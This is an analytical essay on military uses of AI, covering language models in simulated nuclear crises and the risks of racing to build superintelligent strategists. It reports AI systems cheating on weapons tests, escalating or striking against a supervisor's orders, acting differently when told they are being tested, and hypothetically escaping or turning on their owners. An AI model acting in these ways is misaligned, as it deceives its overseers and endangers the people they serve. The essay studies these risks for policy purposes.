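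Weapons tests are slow, costly and often unlike combat. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the Navy had hardly ever fired with a live warhead because each one was expensive. It ran too deep, its magnetic trigger was unreliable and its contact trigger often failed on a square hit. Each fault hid the next, and the Navy took nearly two years of war to fix them all. Peacetime tests had missed these faults even though nobody had meant to deceive anyone. An AI that optimised a torpedo for the same tests would have produced one that passed them but perhaps failed in combat for the same reasons.

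Cheating does more damage when tests are slow. Suppose a test range can try 120 designs a year and an AI supplies 1,000. If 4.1 per cent of the designs are fakes, the range tests about 115 honest designs in a year. If 50.9 per cent are fakes, it tests about 59, and the owner loses about half of the year's progress. In software, the owner could make up the difference by asking the AI for more candidates, but a range that is already full cannot test more designs. Cheating therefore removes far more of the gain in weapons research than in software, even if the range catches every fake.

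Slow tests also limit the gain from an honest AI. If a new missile takes ten years, five for design and five for building and testing, an AI that makes design ten times as fast cuts the total to five and a half years. Unless robots also speed up building and testing, the leader gains a useful head start, but not the century of invention in less than a decade that Aschenbrenner imagines.

Developers could replace many physical tests with simulations, as nuclear laboratories already do. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and it certifies its warheads with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Those models are reliable mainly for designs close to ones the country has exploded. If an AI searched for radically new designs, the simulator would be scoring the designs it models least reliably, and a design that exploited an error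 in the physics code would look like a breakthrough.

How much control automated research needs thus depends on how fast its owner can test the results. For software and AI research, a state needs tests that the AI cannot alter or see in advance, and enough people to act on the results. It can then get much of the benefit even from a model that cheats fairly often, without knowing the model's goals. For weapons that it can test only slowly or in peacetime conditions, the state has to rely more on the AI's honesty, and for a new warhead it would have to do so almost entirely. Cheating in this weapons research wastes scarce tests and can cut the military gain roughly in half. Sabotage would be worse, because the state might learn of it only when the weapons failed in a war that it had started because it trusted them.

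## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In every use of AI described so far, people decided whether to fight and when to stop. An AI strategist would advise on those decisions or make them itself. Researchers can't test such a system in a real nuclear crisis, so they have used games in which a large language model such as Claude plays a national leader in an invented crisis. They record how far the model escalates towards more violent action.

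### The 2024 experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had each of five models run eight imaginary nations at once. On each of 14 turns, every nation saw descriptions of all eight and a summary of events so far. It then chose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack, and could also send messages. The prompt told the models that their choices would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

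The researchers gave a nation −2 points for an action that calmed the situation, 0 for one that kept the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. They averaged the totals across nations and did not show the models the scores. All five models escalated at the start, even when the scenario contained no attack. GPT-3.5 escalated the most of the four models with safety training, and its average score in that scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

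Nuclear strikes were rare for four of the five models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and strikes made up about 0.2 per cent or less of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of its actions, and its stated reason for one was "We have it! Let's use it."

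*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a US-China war game that had no nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or to state the team's moves.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave newer models a longer and more detailed game. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model led one of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and better technology, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

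On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models read only descriptions of these options, but the program gave each one a hidden value between −95 and 1,000. Territory generally shifted towards the side whose option had the higher value, and a lead of five points won the game.

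In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for military targets. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. The mildest choice any model made, pulling forces back to where they had started, accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. Rivals backed down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves that Payne could follow up. After an actual nuclear strike, they backed down 18 per cent of the time by one count in the paper and 14 per cent by another.

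GPT-5.2 won more often and crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use more often when games had deadlines. In open-ended games, it lost all four matches against other models and crossed the threshold in one game of six. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight and crossed the threshold in all eight.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the game's rules caused two of them. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose such an attack, and it did so once, in a scenario whose prompt said that the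 side striking first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction.

Payne reports the accidents but also writes that GPT-5.2, unlike Claude, "proved willing" to reach the top of the scale. That difference is mostly luck. Claude often stopped at a threat against cities, two steps below the top. If accidents happened 10 per cent of the time and each size of accident was equally likely, every such threat had about a 7 per cent chance of becoming all-out war, and ten threats had an even chance of producing at least one. The post also notes that tactical strikes or worse made up at most 11 per cent of any model's actions. For a real state, the share of games with such a strike matters more, because even one would be a disaster.

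### The same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested consistency on a larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In each escalation scenario, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state to choose one of five options: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them.

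Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of these answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The fixed answer options do not explain this inconsistency, because *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found similar inconsistency in advice that five older models wrote in their own words.

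The advice also depended on the country being advised. Averaged across models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, since states have different nuclear doctrines, and the models often cited China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first when advising China.

### Why the models escalate

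The models might escalate because they have a goal of their own that favours it, because they follow prompts that reward winning, or because they do not understand how much harm a nuclear war would do. GPT-5.2 was also tested in a third experiment, which helps to separate these explanations.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a board game against a rival with no nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that the leadership "expects you to WIN" and that no retaliation was possible, and did not mention civilians. Launching always guaranteed victory.

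| GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Choose one of five options for a real state in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Lead a state through a crisis with no deadline | 1 of 6 games |
| Lead a state that must win within 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games |
| Win a board game against a rival that can't retaliate | 90 of 90 runs in English |

The rows count different things, and those for the crisis games may include accidents, but the differences are too large to be explained by a fixed tendency toward nuclear war. The model used nuclear weapons most when the prompt asked only for victory and least when the prompt did not tell it to win. The best single explanation is that the model followed its prompt. This also explains why there were no concessions in Payne's games, where conceding meant losing territory. When Jensen and colleagues asked Gemini for advice without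 giving it a score to win, it recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of answers.

Obedience does not fully explain the launches, because some models did not always launch under the same instructions. In the English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when it had another way to win, but it launched in 90 per cent of runs when it had none. Touchent also found that launch rates varied with the language of the prompt. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs with the English prompt and 17 per cent with the same prompt in Japanese.

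The reasoning Claude Sonnet wrote before choosing suggests why. In 30 English runs where it was already winning easily, it used moral terms such as "civilians" or "genocide" in 13, and launched in one of those. It launched in 11 of the 17 runs without such terms. The model evidently knew what a nuclear strike does to people, but it didn't always use that knowledge when the prompt didn't mention those effects. As Touchent acknowledges, moral words may accompany restraint without causing it.

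A model would show a goal of its own most clearly by escalating against orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. The agents in Payne's games and those of Rivera and colleagues had no supervisor to disobey.

The clearest sign of an independent preference in Payne's games was GPT-5.2's restraint. Without a deadline, it kept avoiding escalation even while it wrote that it was losing. Payne suspects this came from training on human ratings, but he can't prove it from outside OpenAI. A government set on winning would call such a model misaligned, though its makers might call it safe. Anthropic and the Pentagon have much the same disagreement.

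On this evidence, the models mostly pursued the goal they were given and neglected unstated goals that any leader would take for granted, such as keeping the country's own cities intact. This is an alignment failure even without a hostile motive, because a leader who asks an adviser how to win a crisis doesn't want to win regardless of the consequences.

### Aggressive and predictable, or variable

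A model can be consistent without being cautious. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of prompts. It also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers. DeepSeek was the least consistent, with all five runs agreeing on 25 per cent of prompts. Most of its answers recommending nuclear use were to prompts on which it also gave answers that did not.

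A commander could probably make better use of the consistent adviser, provided that somebody had measured its aggression, because the commander could then correct for it. If a model's advice varies and it urges escalation in 30 per cent of runs, a staff that asks five times and follows the majority lowers its chance of receiving that advice from 30 to 16 per cent. A split among the five answers also shows the staff that the model's advice is inconsistent. Repeating the question does not reduce a bias that is the same every time.

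Correcting for a known bias works only if the bias stays the same in a real crisis. GPT-5.2's earlier moves led its opponents to expect it to hold back, and some of them lost when it stopped holding back as a deadline approached. A model can therefore answer a repeated question consistently and still change sharply when the situation changes. Consistency across situations matters more to a commander, and the benchmark's repeated runs don't measure it.

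Predictability can also help the enemy. A rival that can buy or download the same model can rehearse a crisis thousands of times and learn when the model backs down. If both sides rely on one model, they share its tendencies. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, whereas GPT-5.2 against itself played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could be partly chance, but it is a reason to worry about what Payne calls high mutual credibility. Each Claude treated the other's threats as credible, and both escalated faster as a result.

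### What the games leave out

A fair objection to these simulations is that a model may play to win if it recognises a game, as people do in chess, and might behave differently with real missiles. Rivera and colleagues' prompt mentioned real consequences, but the models may not have believed it.

Recognising a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. The models gave less weight to the chance of success and to public support, but did not consistently give more to civilian deaths. A defence ministry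 that announced its safety tests in this way would underestimate how willing the model would be to support starting a war when generals consulted it.

Another objection is that these were ordinary commercial models, which no military had trained for the job. Training clearly makes a large difference, since the raw version of GPT-4 chose nuclear strikes at more than 30 times the rate of any of its trained counterparts. But military training could make a model more or less willing to escalate. A ministry might teach it about the human cost of war, or remove the reluctance that made GPT-5.2 lose. Developers have also replaced most of these models with more capable ones, so the exact rates are already out of date.

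Fixed lists of answers probably make the models' advice look cruder than it would be in practice. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

People also escalate in war games. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game whose players included the serving defence secretary, a conflict with the Soviet Union grew into an all-out nuclear exchange. However, Rivera and colleagues cite evidence that human players tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. They also cite earlier research in which heavily computerised war games led to nuclear use more often, so part of the escalation may come from the abstract format. Neither the benchmark nor Payne's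 tournament tested human players on the same scenarios, so it remains unproven that the newer models are more warlike than people.

### Advice a leader can refuse

Payne doesn't expect governments to give chatbots control of missiles. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he says models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The difference between advising and commanding is large, because a crisis involves many decisions and one mistake can be catastrophic.

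Suppose a model wrongly chooses a nuclear strike in 2 per cent of its decisions, about the highest rate in the benchmark, and a crisis takes 16 decisions, the average length of Payne's games. If the errors are independent, a model with authority to launch would do so in 28 per cent of crises. If the model only advised a leader, the figure would be 3 per cent if the leader refused nine out of ten bad recommendations, and 15 per cent if the leader refused half. Real models' errors are unlikely to be so independent, but the leader's refusals matter a great deal either way. A tired leader with a few minutes to decide would refuse less often, particularly because people tend to defer to machines.

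An AI adviser can also do harm without recommending a strike. The benchmark's models suggested nuclear threats far more readily than nuclear use, and leaders who heard such suggestions every day might come to see threats as routine.

Governments would still have reasons to delegate. An automatic system can respond after an attack has killed the leaders, which was the purpose of the Soviet "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues think automated decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Seven of the nine nuclear powers, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. The benchmark's models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea.

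Delegating command to an AI might even strengthen a threat. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more believable when an automated system backs them, because fewer humans can call them off. A state might then gain leverage from an AI that it could not fully control. But it gains only if the rival backs down, and in Payne's games rivals usually didn't. Payne also scored victory by territory and subtracted nothing for a nuclear strike on the winner's own soil. Claude's eight wins in 12 games are therefore weak evidence about whether its advice would benefit a country whose enemy could retaliate.

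Messages between leaders would also become less trustworthy. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but in 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious moves it went further than it had announced. If a president promised restraint over the hotline, the agent could break that promise by going further.

An AI adviser needs roughly the control that Maven's users needed. The leader must be able to question it, compare it with other models and refuse its advice, and must have time to do so. Its inconsistency makes its advice less useful, and its readiness to threaten adds a danger that grows as time runs short. An AI commander with authority to act would have to weigh harms that its orders do not mention, behave in a real crisis as it did in tests, and stop when told. Together these requirements come close to full alignment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control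 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds that there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model would not escalate catastrophically. An AI commander's faults might not stop it from winning territory, but a single mistaken launch could do its owner far more harm than the territory was worth.

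## Superintelligence as a strategist for the state

The language models in the war games chose from lists of actions that people could read and refuse. A superintelligent strategist, by contrast, would be valuable because it would find plans that no human staff would think of and carry them out faster than people could follow. A government would set an aim, such as making a rival's nuclear missiles useless, and the system would choose the means, write the malware, design the weapons and change the plan as the rival reacted.

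Aschenbrenner's forecast ends with something like this, and others have called for steps towards it. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. The same year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", though he has since asked AI companies to slow down.

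Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a race but describe what the winner would gain in similar terms. If only one country had superintelligence, they write, it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, because superintelligence could speed up every later military invention. A state with what they call "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise its enemies' nuclear weapons and decide those countries' fate. Only the monopoly clearly amounts to a decisive advantage, since a great power that still had its nuclear missiles could refuse to give in.

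### The trap in the case for racing

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who believes superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage should be afraid to compete for it. They take this premise from supporters of a race and work out what else follows from it, without trying to show that it is true.

A race to build superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to succeed gains a decisive advantage suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual gain. The system must also be able to undermine a great power's nuclear deterrent and beat any other AI that exists at the time, which would probably require it to pursue goals on its own. But the United States and China have much the same kinds of missiles, submarines and computer networks, so a system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's if the United States lost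 control of it.

The same premise makes losing control more likely. If AI improves very quickly around the level of superintelligence, methods that controlled the weaker systems may fail on the stronger ones, and researchers will have little time to find new methods. A race also gives governments a reason to move money and staff from control research to making AI more capable.

The argument that a loss of control would be very bad is stronger than the argument that it is likely, but it has a gap. A system that beats China with American factories, money and bases behind it may not be able to beat America without them. This dependence would protect the government for a while, but it would shrink as the government gave the system access to networks, weapons and factories. The government would have to give that access to get much use from a strategist that acts for itself. The system might also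 find other help. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running, and they cite a warning that it could send its code to foreign governments with a promise of world domination.

A system that could defeat its owner might still not try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that an AI would seek a takeover only if it had a realistic chance of success and chose its plan partly because it expected the plan to lead to a takeover. The trap would give an AI that chance, but it gives us little reason to think the AI would choose such a plan. Katzke and Futerman write that they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, yet they conclude that its probability would be high. Their reasons show only that a sudden leap is riskier than a gradual one. A government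 would also want to know how much riskier, since a sudden leap might carry a 3 per cent or a 60 per cent risk if a gradual one carried 1 per cent.

### A strategist that serves its owner for a while

The Center for AI Policy argues that a misaligned AI is as useless as a nuclear missile that nobody can aim. In its examples, an advanced AI told to hack an enemy's servers might hack its owner's instead, because that was the easiest way to seize control of its own reward, and one told to design a biological weapon might release a plague at home. The Center concludes that it wouldn't matter if China were first to build a misaligned AI of this kind, because the AI would weaken China.

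This is hard to accept for a system as powerful as the one Katzke and Futerman describe. They consider a Chinese loss of control as bad for the United States as Chinese domination, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would have no reason to stay in China. The comparison with a missile is also misleading. A fault in a missile's guidance usually becomes apparent on its first flight, but an AI strategist with its own goals could serve its owner well for as long as doing so suited those goals.

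Renaissance Italy had capable but misaligned strategists. In 1447 the republic that ruled Milan hired the mercenary commander Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He won a major battle for Milan in 1448, made his own agreement with Venice a few weeks later, and by 1450 was Duke of Milan. His victories helped Milan, but they also made him harder to dismiss.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. He thinks the owner of a superintelligence would lose power even without a betrayal. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he writes that people have meaningful control of an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

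Maven's users could do most of this if they had the time. The owners of a superintelligent strategist would probably lose the ability to understand its decisions first, because they would use it to find plans they can't work out themselves. Being able to override its decisions would then be much less useful, since they could not tell which ones to override. They might still be able to shut it down, but doing so during a war could make them lose.

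Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of the company's speed. If the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company experiences 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If the executive takes ten minutes to make a decision, the staff wait a full working day. Jack Clark of Anthropic calls the analogy "quite persuasive" in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025). He describes how well-meaning employees find ways around the executive so that the company can keep working, and gradually take over the decisions.

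The company analogy separates alignment from control because nobody in the company is disloyal. Aguirre argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for humans to have meaningful control over it. A state might then get everything it wanted from a war without having decided how to fight it or when to stop. He concludes that AI "more and more" absorbs power as it becomes more capable and autonomous, and that the first country to build superintelligence would not possess it for long.

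Aguirre may be asking leaders to understand more than they need to. Presidents can't follow the physics of a warhead, but they can rely on weapons scientists because other scientists of similar ability check the work and the government can dismiss any of them. Only other AI systems could check a superintelligence, and they might share its blind spots. Aguirre allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible if engineers mathematically verified each system and expanded its abilities gradually. But nobody has defined "serve the national interest" precisely enough to prove that a system does it. The method would also be slow, which would make it unattractive to a government in a race.

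An obedient superintelligence could also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people directing a decisive system would hold the same advantage over their own country as over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. They argue that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as armies want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A perfectly obedient strategist could win a war for the United States and also help its operators overthrow the constitution. Asking for "aligned" AI does not settle whether it should ever refuse its operators, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a much weaker system showed.

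### Whether control could be good enough

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a highly capable AI would be a superweapon only for a state that could control it. Such a state would threaten its rivals' survival, but if it lost control of the AI, it would threaten everyone's. Rivals would have a reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to spy on it first, then secretly corrupt the AI's training, then hack the power and cooling systems of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If the standoff held, no state would get far enough to find out whether it could control a superintelligence.

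Rendall and colleagues doubt that rivals would be so vigilant. Officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival could see the other side's AI improving itself explosively, but by then it might be too late to stop the AI.

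Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of Katzke and Futerman's argument about whether control is possible. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies, which amounts to a million human researchers. If 1,000 people supervised it, each would have to follow the work of 1,000 researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling this process to steering a large institution, which takes constant correction because it can drift from its mission. Nobody could rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. They think that starting the process at full speed with today's safeguards would make loss of control "highly likely and the default". Their main reply to Katzke and Futerman is therefore that a state could win if it kept control, though they do not expect that it would.

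In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz agrees that current methods of making AI follow instructions won't work on superintelligence, though he takes some comfort that researchers largely know this. Aschenbrenner shares the more hopeful view that AI will help find better methods before they are needed. That requires a state to rely on AIs to do research in the area where their mistakes are hardest to detect, and current models already cheat on some research tasks and overstep their instructions.

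*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a loss of control might not be so terrible. It uses evolutionary biology and game theory to suggest that even a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. But the patterns it relies on come from agents that can all hurt one another. A system that could disarm a great power might have little to fear from people, so the essay is more reassuring about AI at roughly human level than about a superintelligent strategist.

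### Could bounded tools be enough?

If an autonomous superintelligence is too dangerous to own, a state could try to gain a decisive advantage with more limited AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, recommends "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks people could join such tools into larger systems and still oversee them, and that these systems would be a real source of national power, though he does not say the power would be decisive.

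Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no AI weak enough to be safe could be strong enough to perform a "pivotal act", something that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is a system that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He does not recommend this, but thinks it shows roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. He says nobody has named one that a harmless AI could perform and that people could not already perform without it. The people and companies who would resist a weak AI could stop it if it were no more capable than they are, but an AI that can do what they can't is no longer safe merely because it is weak.

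He adds that it is hard to confine an AI's skills to approved uses, because a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky's pivotal act is harder than gaining a decisive advantage, because it has to stop every other AI developer in the world, including companies. A state could impose its will on China or Russia without doing that. But his safety standard is much lower than full alignment. He would accept a system that carried out the act with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doubts that current methods can meet even that standard.

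One working example would refute Yudkowsky's claim that only a dangerous AI could give its owner the power to stop every rival. The system would have to be unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, give its owner that power, and do something people could not have done without it. A program that could do nothing except track every missile submarine and mobile launcher for months would come close if its owner also had the weapons to destroy them. Inspection software might be another candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a data centre and report only whether it was keeping to an agreement, without revealing its secrets. If countries used such software to enforce a ban on superintelligence, a modest tool would have done what Yudkowsky says requires a dangerous one, though nobody would have gained a decisive advantage.

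The evidence so far is mixed. AI has found weaknesses in internet cryptography, which shows that it can outdo people at something great powers care about without being a strategist. But the models that found them were general systems rather than specialized codebreaking tools, which fits Yudkowsky's point about skills that spread. The discoveries also did not stop anyone from building AI. Yudkowsky's claim is still inferred from the failure to find a counterexample, and it would be stronger if more people had seriously looked for one.

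The Manhattan Trap argues that an AI able to defeat a rival could also defeat the state that owns it. This central step does not apply to narrow systems, and a state might build its advantage from many of them, such as the separate programs in a disarming strike. None of these programs could defeat the state that owned them, so the damage from a fault in one would be limited to what that program could do.

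Katzke and Futerman partly anticipate this. They accept that several superhuman narrow systems might bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI. But they expect a gradual lead to spread across borders, and the losing side to see it coming and interfere long before it became decisive. They therefore think the narrow route would be safer but would not give a decisive advantage. The cases of drones, software flaws and a disarming strike mostly support them.

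But a state could gain a sudden advantage without general AI. It could develop five narrow systems in secret over several years and connect them in a month. The atomic bomb, which had no goals of its own, arrived suddenly and gave the United States a four-year monopoly, though it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building one. If a state did assemble a decisive advantage from narrow systems, it would not need to align a general superintelligence first.

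Some of the danger could return through the people and systems that build and coordinate the five systems. If a general AI invented all five in a hurry, its owners would have to trust it. If an AI coordinated them in battle because people were too slow, it would be close to the autonomous strategist that the state was trying to avoid. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an army could lose control through small decisions that each saved time or money, until it could not fight without its AI. But a government could notice such a loss and reverse at least part of it, which it could not do with a superintelligence that resisted.

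### When a race is worth the risk

The choice between racing and refraining depends on how likely a state is to keep control of the AI and how bad it would be to lose it. Suppose a government values winning at 100, the status quo at 0 and losing control at −1,000. If *p* is its chance of keeping control, racing is worth 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which is better than the status quo only if *p* is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91 per cent. If losing control is valued at only −100, the threshold is 50 per cent. The table shows the threshold under other assumptions.

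| Assumption | Chance of control needed |
|---|---|
| Losing control costs 100 | 50% |
| Losing control costs 1,000 | 91% |
| Losing control costs 10,000 | 99% |
| Costs 1,000, and a controlled AI is decisive only half the time | 95% |
| Costs 1,000, and racing adds a 5% chance of a war that is equally bad | 96% |
| Costs 1,000, and refraining leaves a 20% chance that a rival builds it, with a 90% chance of controlling it, and the rival's victory costs 100 | 87% |
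| Costs 1,000, and refraining leaves a 20% chance of something equally bad | 73% |

Hendrycks and colleagues recall a much stricter standard. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. In these terms, that limit implies that the disaster is about 330,000 times as bad as winning is good. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 per cent rather than fall behind.

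The war row reflects the danger that a frightened rival would attack first. Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if it kept its progress secret, or if its rivals either did not understand the stakes or thought they could win. They doubt that anyone could hide such a large project, and the other two conditions either remove the reason to race or make the race dangerously close. If the chance of such a war rose above about 9 per cent, racing would not be worthwhile even with perfect control.

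The last row is their example of why a government might race anyway. They imagine that the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, and considers Chinese domination as bad as an uncontrolled AI. On the scale used here, racing is then worth −10 and refraining −200, so the government races although it expects to end up worse off than it is today. The result depends heavily on equating subordination to China with a catastrophe for humanity. If a Chinese victory were worth −100, as in the row above, a 90 per cent chance of control would only just justify racing.

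Katzke and Futerman propose avoiding a race through an agreement that both sides can verify. They call the situation a trust dilemma, meaning that each state prefers to refrain from racing if the other refrains, but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. This is a very optimistic estimate of how much trust is needed. If the state left behind got −10 instead of 0, the threshold would be 58 per cent.

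*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, with Aguirre as a co-author) tests the idea with a fuller model. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, which harms both states. A state that pauses does not create that risk but is more likely to lose. If evenly matched states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, the model's formulas give it an 82 per cent chance of winning. The next table uses those formulas to show how bad losing control must be, as a multiple of the value of winning, before one of two evenly matched states prefers to pause.

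| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty about who would win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but the loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 50% risk, winner takes all | 0 | 73 |

With an 85 per cent chance of control, the simple calculation and the model both favour racing if losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, and refraining if it would be ten times as bad. They differ between these extremes. The simple calculation leaves out the rival's choice and has a single turning point, where losing control is 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The model has two, at 1.6 and 8.9. Between them, both states pause if each expects the other to pause, and both race if each expects the other to race, so Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is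 right for this range. Below 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome, and above 8.9, both states would pause without an agreement.

A large lead changes this. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. Under the formulas, the leader does better to pause whatever its rival does, but the rival does better to race even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. A country that is well ahead may be best placed to be cautious, but its caution would not stop its rival from racing.

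In the last row of the table, where the risk is 50 per cent, pausing is better against a rival that pauses, even if losing control is no worse than losing the race. But against a rival that races, racing is better unless losing control is 73 times as bad as winning is good. The model ties risk to speed, so a rival that takes a 50 per cent risk wins almost every time. More dangerous AI therefore makes an agreement to pause more valuable without making either state more willing to stop alone.

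In this model, someone still wins safely after a pause, whereas most real proposals are for a long moratorium that would delay the prize for everyone. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one such proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The 15 per cent risk is also uncertain, because Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which researchers estimated the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI in general, not from a race between states.

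Roussel and colleagues think losing control is increasingly seen as harmful, and cite opinion polls, warnings by scientists and the international safety summits that began in 2023. Public concern may well be rising, but the American military strategy of January 2026 put speed ahead of worries about imperfect alignment. If that reflects how the government weighs the risks, either it is still on the side of these thresholds where states race, or it thinks it is likely to keep control.

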